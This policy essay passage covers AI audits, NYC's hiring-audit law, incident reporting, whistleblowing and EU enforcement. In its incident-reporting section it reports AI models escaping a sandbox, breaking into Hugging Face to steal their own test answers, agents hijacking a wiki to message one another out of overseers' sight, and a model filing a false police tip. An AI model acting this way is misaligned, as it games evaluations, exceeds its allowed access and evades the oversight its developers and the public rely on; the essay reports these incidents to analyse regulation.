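| May the auditor sell consulting to the same client? | Largely yes | Mostly no |
| Who writes auditing standards? | The profession | The PCAOB, with approval by the financial regulator |
| Who inspects the auditor's work? | Other accounting firms | The PCAOB, every year for the largest firms |
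| Who pays the inspectors? | The profession | A levy on listed companies and, since 2010, brokers |
| Who pays the auditor? | The audited company | The audited company |

The reform was limited, as the last row shows. Congress left companies paying for their own audits and relied on inspectors and independent directors to counteract auditors' incentive to please the companies that pay them.

Inspection seems to help. Some countries have refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audit companies listed in the United States. In a 2016 study in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors subject to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so this evidence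 is weaker than that from the experiment in Gujarat.

Two decades of inspection haven't made financial auditing reliable, however. In 46% of the audits that PCAOB staff examined in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower. These failures occurred even though financial auditors have detailed standards, licences and a century of practice. AI auditors have little of this, so they will probably do worse at first.

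Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. They also warn that a law requiring many audits at once could encourage firms to produce poor ones in large numbers. A new duty should therefore start with the systems that can do the most harm and expand as the number of competent auditors grows.

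The supervisor of the loan market could begin without a new institution by repeating one in ten audits, chosen at random after the auditor has reported. If a firm did 20 careless audits, the supervisor would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) of repeating at least one. This would deter firms only if those caught inventing evidence lost their place on the approved list.

### Do audits change what companies do?

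Critics argue that audits mainly make companies look responsible. Goodman and Trehu (2022) call this *audit-washing* in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, and warn that poorly defined audits can give false assurance about a company's practices. In January 2021, for example, the hiring-software company HireVue announced that an outside audit had found no fairness problems in its assessments, but the auditor had looked at only one type, for people early in their careers.

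Other audits have been followed by real changes. A 2018 audit of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph found that it misjudged darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men, and named the three companies responsible. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later and added two companies.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate about a year later |
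|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved, and the two others still had high error rates. This only suggests that naming the companies helped, because nobody chose them at random and the software might have improved anyway. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, so they could improve that result without fixing related problems.

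The evidence from Gujarat is stronger. When auditors there began to report honestly, factories cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut the most. The state regulator could order a plant to close and used its harshest penalties mainly for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an accurate reading.

The critics therefore seem right only about audits whose scope and publicity the company controls. In both studies, someone outside the company measured a specific number, and either the public or a regulator with real powers could see it. Under the White House Accord, the six companies don't have to publish their auditors' findings or give them to a regulator, so any change will depend largely on their boards. If the auditor reported the 11-point gap directly to the loan vendor's banks and their supervisor, with a date for the next measurement, the vendor would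 have to explain to its customers why it was still selling version 3.2 for freelancers.

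## New York City's hiring audits as a worked case

Unlike the companies that signed the accord, employers in New York City must publish their auditors' findings. The city's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. It was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Researchers and state officials have since examined both the audits and the agency in charge of them.

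### What the law requires

The employer must obtain an audit each year and, before using the tool, post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the results for each group. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The rules that accompany the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) let an employer do this through one general notice on its careers page. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

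The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined this narrowly. An employer needs an audit if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decision and two other criteria 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score and a manager's rating 50% each. It relies on the score more than the first employer does, but it needs no audit because the score doesn't outweigh the rating.

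The auditor can't have helped to develop or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the system, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

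### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group to get that group's *impact ratio*. The following example is invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 300 |
| Selected | 120 | 63 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 21% |
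| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70 |

Under the *four-fifths rule*, a guideline in US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection method has a discriminatory effect, even if nobody intended one. To reach 0.80, this tool would have had to select 72 women (24%), nine more than it did. An employer can sometimes justify a lower ratio, and can still face some claims with a higher one.

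The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women, but the law doesn't require results by age or disability.

An employer whose tool scores 0.70 must publish that figure but may keep using the tool. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no specific action on the results. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but DCWP passes complaints about it to the city's Commission on Human Rights. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) explains the theory behind this design, which is that publicity and applicants' choices would push employers and vendors towards fairer tools, so the law would not need to set a minimum. Federal protection against discrimination also weakened in April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects alone.

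Ratios for small groups are unstable. In one of the city's worked examples, only one of 14 combined groups has a ratio below 0.80. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave this ratio out because the group makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the group's size, its selection rate and the reason for the omission. Leaving the ratio out makes statistical sense, but it removes the only warning in the table. In the published reports that Wright and colleagues studied, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

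### Tools that give a score

Some tools only score each candidate and leave the decision to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest one. In the city's example of a "culture fit" score, 75% of Hispanic men are above the median but only 25% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result would also meet its duty by publishing it.

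Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it doesn't capture differences across the whole range of scores. They make the same criticism of the city's earlier draft, which compared average scores. In their theoretical examples, the city's measures seemed to underestimate bias.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 men and 100 women, 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 17 of them are men, the interview rates are 17% for men and 3% for women, a ratio of 0.18.

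A better rule would test the score at the pass mark the employer uses, just as a test of the loan model should use the bank's pass mark of 60. This is harder when a vendor commissions one audit for many employers with different pass marks. In that case, the city could require ratios at several points, such as the top 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of scores.

### What a published ratio can hide

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. They concluded that these 116 audits, from 44 reports, were inadequate as evaluations of bias.

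One reason is missing data, since many applicants don't state their sex or race. The auditor must report how many people this affects, but not their results, and the city doesn't allow auditors to infer the missing details. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men (30%) and 81 of 300 women (27%), so the published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90. Another 100 applicants left the question blank, and the tool selected five of them. If all 100 were women, the true rate for women is 86 of 400, or 21.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.80 in this way.

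Another problem is that a vendor can pool data from several employers into one audit, even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. For the first, the tool selects 40 men and 20 women, and for the second, 20 men and 40 women. The ratio is 0.50 for each job but 1.00 for the pooled data, because the tool selected 60 men and 60 women in total. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, similarly reports a Stanford study's finding that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

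An employer with too little data of its own may also use test data. DCWP has set no requirements for test data and lets the auditor decide how much real data is enough.

### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

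They confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may use no automated tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may be hiding a bad result. It may also have posted the audit where the students didn't look, or sent its notices by email. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer broke the law. Most of the employers in their sample hire Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent shops or warehouses.

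The published results looked good, with only about 2% to 4% of 386 impact ratios below 0.80 (the paper's own figures differ slightly). But Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023, and the auditors among them said that, in their experience, many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.80. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.80, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

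The interview sample is small, and some of the researchers belonged to groups that had commented on the city's draft rules. But the auditors had little reason to falsely claim that clients ignored their work. The most likely explanation for the good results is that employers choose to publish audits with favorable results.

Groves and colleagues also heard that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The law places its duties on employers, although vendors usually hold the model and its training data. Most vendors are based outside New York, which limits the city's power over them.

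### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. His staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's public information line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one case in which the caller was advised to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

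DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, which concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and the posting of results. These potential breaches weren't proven, but DCWP had made little effort to look for any. It hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

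The choice of companies was a worse problem. All 32 came from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. DCWP was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply, and could not have caught one that published nothing through this review.

In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner had already told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). In its reply to the comptroller, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of his 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, more technical help and closer reviews of audits, but declined to study why complaints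 were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without them, or to investigate all 17 potential breaches fully.

Mayuga's point about resources is fair, but the small number of complaints is very weak evidence of compliance because three-quarters of the test calls were misrouted.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded DCWP's budget and staff. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. The agency also has a new Research and Analytics Division, which could do the checks that DCWP declined to do under Mayuga. Through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the City Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. More staff should help, but some obstacles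 are in the law itself.

### Where the duty fails

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Of the 26 that answered Wright and colleagues, 23 said it didn't apply to them. Some were surely right, but nobody had checked. Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. The city could instead require every employer that scores or ranks applicants by computer to submit a short statement, with a reason if it claims an exemption. An inspector could then check a claim such as "the score counts for half" against a sample of hiring records.

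Missing audits are also hard to detect because each employer posts its own report and the city keeps no public collection. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for reports and found that some employers and auditors had replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address. A central register would let DCWP list expired audits in minutes. It would also preserve old results, without which no one can tell whether a tool is improving.

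Waiting for complaints works especially badly for this duty because applicants usually learn about an automated tool from the employer's notice. If an employer uses a tool without sending notice, the people it rejects do not know they have a reason to complain. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but the state auditors concluded that the agency had this power and rarely used it. A new law should grant it expressly.

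The fines can be large, but an employer pays them only if it is caught. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500. Each day of use counts separately, so a full year at the top rate comes to $547,500. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and the city catches one in every 100 employers that skip it each year (both figures are invented). Even if those caught pay the maximum, the average fine per employer that skips the audit is $5,475, little more than a quarter of the audit's price.

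Publishing a bad ratio can cost an employer far more than breaking the audit law, because a rejected applicant could use the ratio as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues suggest that some lawyers therefore advise clients that it is safer to break the law. If auditors had to send every result directly to the city, an employer could no longer hide a ratio of 0.70 after paying for the audit.

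Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes different approaches in Illinois and Connecticut. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, a prohibition missing from New York City's law. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027 but no audits, although its courts may consider an employer's own bias testing in discrimination cases. This gives employers some reason to test, but the public may never see the test results.

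### What the law did create

In the law's defense, employers previously had no duty to publish any of this. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes the law as the most developed audit mandate of its time, even though only 19 audits had appeared in the first six months. Gerchick and colleagues have since turned the 116 audits they found into an open dataset, with code for adding new ones. Researchers were able to find the faults described above largely because employers published enough information.

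The law also gave auditors a reason to develop their methods. Lam and colleagues designed audit criteria for it that go beyond the impact ratio to cover how a company governs its tool and assesses the risks. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm built to automate the required tests, and report problems with data and metrics. Both teams do this work for a living, so their interest in it doesn't prove that applicants benefit. But auditors elsewhere can now start from working methods and a list of known mistakes.

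This defence is convincing about the audit practice but much less so about the data. Employers choose whether to publish, so the 116 audits can't show how biased New York's hiring tools are or whether the tools have improved since 2023. The city could fix this by collecting the results of every audit itself, without changing the formula.

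## Detecting and punishing breaches

The loan vendor's supervisor would repeat the mistake of New York's agency if it looked only at what the vendor had chosen to document. If the vendor's file omits the 11-point gap for freelancers, the supervisor can still learn of it from a report by the vendor, a complaint from a client or applicant, an employee who speaks up, or a test by the supervisor's own staff. It needs these sources because opaque systems make it hard for regulators to enforce the law, as NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) observes.

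### Incident reports

An *incident report* is a company's account to a regulator of something that went wrong. In July 2025, only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since added reporting duties for frontier models.

| | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
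|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Same as California |
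| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

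The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models defines "undue delay" in days. A company that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* presents New York's 72-hour deadline as more demanding than Europe's rules, which is true for most incidents but not for an attack that seriously disrupts a power grid.

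The triggers for reporting matter more than the deadlines, because most require someone to be harmed first. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to report under Article 73 of the AI Act, usually within 15 days. If version 3.2 of the loan model unlawfully turned away women, the vendor would have to report it as a breach of a law that protects fundamental rights. EU equality law doesn't list freelancers as a protected group, so the vendor would probably not have to report the 11-point gap.

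### How the rules coped with the incidents of 2026

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models against the definition of a reportable incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four triggers require actual harm of kinds that didn't occur. The fourth requires that the model deceived its developer, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The models stole the answers to their own test, but it isn't clear that they hid this from OpenAI, and the break-in did little damage, far short of mass casualties. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably owed no report. Even if it did, the laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

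Whether EU law requires companies to report such incidents is also disputed. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Their opponents can cite the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, because OpenAI attributed the break-in mainly to a model it had never released. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear how it applies to a test that was supposed to stay in the laboratory. The European Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this didn't give companies legal certainty. He is right, and the uncertainty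 benefits companies that would rather not report incidents.

His colleague Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The complaint is fair for Parliament and the public, but less clearly so for the regulator, because Bastians and Herbosch report that OpenAI also told the AI Office.

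A report after the break-in would have come too late in any case. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's later admission that it had seen models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. That was a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the code of practice mentions near misses three times, as grounds for a company to reconsider its own risks, and that the Act never mentions them. OpenAI could therefore note the escapes in May without telling any authority.

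OpenAI did file a report about another incident. In the spring its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other, writing roughly 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leadership found out. The Commission won't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. Nobody was hurt and nothing was stolen, so Hennis doubts that the Act required a report. The case also involved many agents acting together. Tech Policy Press had criticised the Commission's draft guidance on incidents for assuming that one system fails once and causes one harm.

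The gap is widest for an incident at Anthropic. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model already on sale, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders while Anthropic was testing models or using them internally. Anthropic reported the case on 9 October. The tip had been filtered out as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. No trigger in the table clearly covers a false tip that misleads nobody. Even if one did, California's 15-day reporting period would start only when Anthropic discovered the incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs can report later than one that checks them daily.

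Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous abilities and security failures before anyone is harmed. They would accept a brief notice first and the details later, so that staff can deal with the problem. A supervisor could apply this to the loan vendor by requiring it to compare its error rates for employees and freelancers every month. If the gap exceeded five points, the vendor would send a one-line notice within three working days and a full account within thirty. It wouldn't have to decide whether anyone was at fault. Skipping the monthly comparison would itself be a breach, so the vendor couldn't put off reporting a gap by not checking for one.

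### Complaints

The AI Office has opened three channels for people outside it. PPC Land describes who may use each one.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises itself, such as those inside very large platforms | No |
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model | Breaches by the model's provider, such as missing documentation | No |
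| Whistleblower tool | People who work with a provider, including employees, contractors and shareholders | Breaches by providers within the AI Office's remit | Yes |

The designer can't use any of these against her bank. National authorities handle credit scoring, so she has to find out which one is responsible in her country and whether it has started work.

The loan vendor could use the second channel, a signed complaint to the AI Office, if the developer of the language model that reads bank statements refused to supply the information listed in Annex XII. But the developer could read that complaint, because companies under investigation have a right to see the file, which the Commission keeps for ten years after the case closes. A vendor with nine employees will hesitate to accuse a supplier it can't easily replace. A low number of complaints would therefore be weak evidence of compliance,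 as it was in New York.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report things no outsider would think to ask about, such as the meeting where the vendor's sales director asked to release version 3.2 despite the gap. The Commission launched its AI Act whistleblower tool in late November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Its secure inbox lets the AI Office ask informants questions without learning their names.

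Anonymity is useful but often fails in practice, because an employer can guess who made a report if only four people were at the meeting it describes. Informants also need legal protection. For people who report breaches of the AI Act, that protection began only in August 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned when the tool opened. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers now forbids employers to retaliate against them. If an employer dismisses someone who has made a report, it must prove that it had another reason.

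That rule gives strong protection to an employee in Paris but much less to one in San Francisco, where most frontier developers are, because EU authorities can't order an American company to reinstate her. SB 53 fills part of this gap. It forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as a billing engineer who sees an alarming log, have to rely on more general laws.

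Both laws protect employees who report concerns to authorities or inside the company. Neither clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR, although companies increasingly invite evaluators to find problems.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in October 2026 involved this kind of contact. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that the two sides gave different reasons.

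OpenAI called it a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests. The three also wrote that how OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made its staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

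Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if he works on safety. But the researchers' worry about their colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. An employee who reads that contact with an evaluator was at issue, and can't find out what contact was allowed, will probably say less to the next evaluator.

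A written rule agreed before the evaluator arrives would reduce this risk. It could list the few things staff may not share, such as model weights and customers' data, and allow them to share everything else. It could also let the evaluator publicly report that a contact was dismissed during the review. A regulator that relies on outside evaluators should require both provisions.

### The regulator's own tests

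Reports, complaints and tips all depend on someone coming forward. If the law let a lending supervisor's staff pose as applicants, the supervisor could instead send the bank paired applications like those the auditor sent to the loan model. These would go through the bank's whole process, so they would also catch the two-year income rule, which no one at the vendor would think to report.

Some tests need no cooperation from the companies. Hennis notes that the code of practice suggests companies watch public forums and software repositories for unusual patterns of use. The AI Office could do the same, or pay researchers to do it, and might then have found the German wiki itself.

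### What the Commission can do

When the AI Office suspects that a provider of a general-purpose model has broken the Act, it usually starts with technical dialogue, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". If that fails, the Office can use a series of formal powers it has had since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out these powers. The Office could turn to them, for example, if it suspected that the model reading the designer's bank statements had undisclosed faults and talks with the provider failed.

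1. *Request information.* The office can demand the developer's technical documentation, test reports and other records. It can also interview staff, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.
2. *Evaluate the model.* If the documents aren't enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert about systemic risk, the office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do it. It can demand access to the source code.
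3. *Order changes.* The office can require the developer to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. If the developer offers suitable commitments first, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
4. *Restrict sale.* In the worst cases, the Commission can require the developer to limit the model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.
5. *Fine.* The ceiling is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

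Accounts of the last two powers conflict. Barry Scannell, a lawyer quoted by MLex, said the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. Article 93 of the Act explicitly gives it that power, but he has a point about its limits, because a developer that ignores the order faces only another fine, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for companies that refuse information or access. Article 101 sets it at 3%, the same ceiling as for the breach a refusal might conceal.

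An implementing regulation in force since 10 August governs how this works in practice, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before any fine, the company can see the file and answer the preliminary findings in writing, which is fair but takes time.

PPC Land reports that the amended Act adds inspections and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for AI systems (as opposed to models) that the AI Office supervises directly. Unlike a single fine, daily penalties increase the total owed the longer a company delays. A company with €2 billion in annual turnover, or about €5.5 million a day, could owe up to €274,000 for each day of delay.

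### The first requests and the planned investigations

On 24 August, three weeks after getting its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, infers from these requests that the office now expects companies to have classified their models, written their documentation and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. MLex reports that more than 30 companies worldwide received requests.

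Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said the main topics included external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, such as whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports both her speeches). OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

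Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision could slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which makes the disputed research exemption relevant again.

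Such a case would be worth bringing even if the Commission lost. Without a ruling, every developer can keep choosing the reading of the Act that suits it. If the court ruled that the Act doesn't cover tests on unreleased models, legislators would at least know what to change.

### Who does the work

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team. Those two teams have about two people for each company that received a request, and they have other duties, whereas METR has six people inside Anthropic alone.

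The 38 additional staff are only a proposal and depend on the EU's 2027 budget, though some news reports described them as a new team already at work. Christoph cites a study by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Access to models is a problem too, alongside pay and staff numbers. The Next Web reported in the summer that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

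National authorities matter more to the designer, and many are further behind. According to 高 (2026), in the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would act as their single contact point, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. In August 2026, the European Commission gave no newer count in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but warned that enforcement depends on member states properly designating and funding these bodies. Even the eight may not be ready to enforce the rules, because a country can notify a contact point that has no inspectors.

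With so few staff, an authority has to choose its cases. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, quoted by Soares, wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That makes sense for catastrophic risks. A national lending supervisor should choose differently, because a small vendor's model can lead to as many loan refusals as a large vendor's. It could rank models for inspection by the number of refusals each year and add a random few from the bottom of the list, so that any vendor could be inspected.

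### The fine on X

The best European precedent for punishing poor transparency is the €120 million fine that the European Commission imposed on the social network X in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act. The Commission fined X for selling "verified" badges without meaningfully checking who the buyers were, running a public advertising archive that lacked information such as who had paid for the ads, and obstructing researchers' access to public data.

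Two features of the decision are useful for AI. The Commission didn't have to prove that any advertisement or badge had harmed anyone, because the missing information was itself the breach. The duties were also specific enough that an official could check the archive and see that the payer's name was missing, which is much easier than proving that instructions are not "sufficiently transparent".

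The case also shows how slow enforcement is. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023, four months after the rules began to apply to X, and took two years to reach a decision on fairly simple facts. X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine in February 2026, and such cases often take two years or more. At this pace, an AI developer would have replaced the model in question several times before paying a fine.

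Enforcement also carries political risks. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in the summer of 2026.

### What a fine is worth

A rational company compares the cost of complying with the fine it can expect:

expected fine = probability of being caught × size of the fine

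For a company with worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is €60 million. If the regulator catches one breach in a hundred, the expected fine is at most €0.6 million. If honest testing would cost the company €3 million a year, it saves money by skipping it. To remove the incentive, the regulator would have to catch at least one breach in twenty and impose the maximum fine every time. If its usual fine is a tenth of the maximum, it would have to catch one in two.

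| Chance of being caught | Expected fine if the regulator imposes the maximum | Expected fine at a tenth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €0.6 million | €0.06 million |
| 5% | €3 million | €0.3 million |
| 20% | €12 million | €1.2 million |
| 50% | €30 million | €3 million |

The 1% detection rate is an assumption. Nobody knows the real rate, because undetected breaches don't appear in any statistics. It is probably higher for the largest developers, whom journalists, rivals and researchers watch, than for a little-known loan vendor. The calculation also leaves out reputation, legal fees and managers who want to obey the law.

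It still shows why legislators shouldn't rely on a high maximum fine. To raise the expected fine from €0.6 million to €6 million, they could either increase the ceiling to 30% of turnover, which courts would be reluctant to uphold, or fund enough inspectors to catch one breach in ten. In a 2013 review of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Companies may weigh risks more carefully than ordinary offenders do, but they too are unlikely to be deterred by a fine they don't expect to pay.

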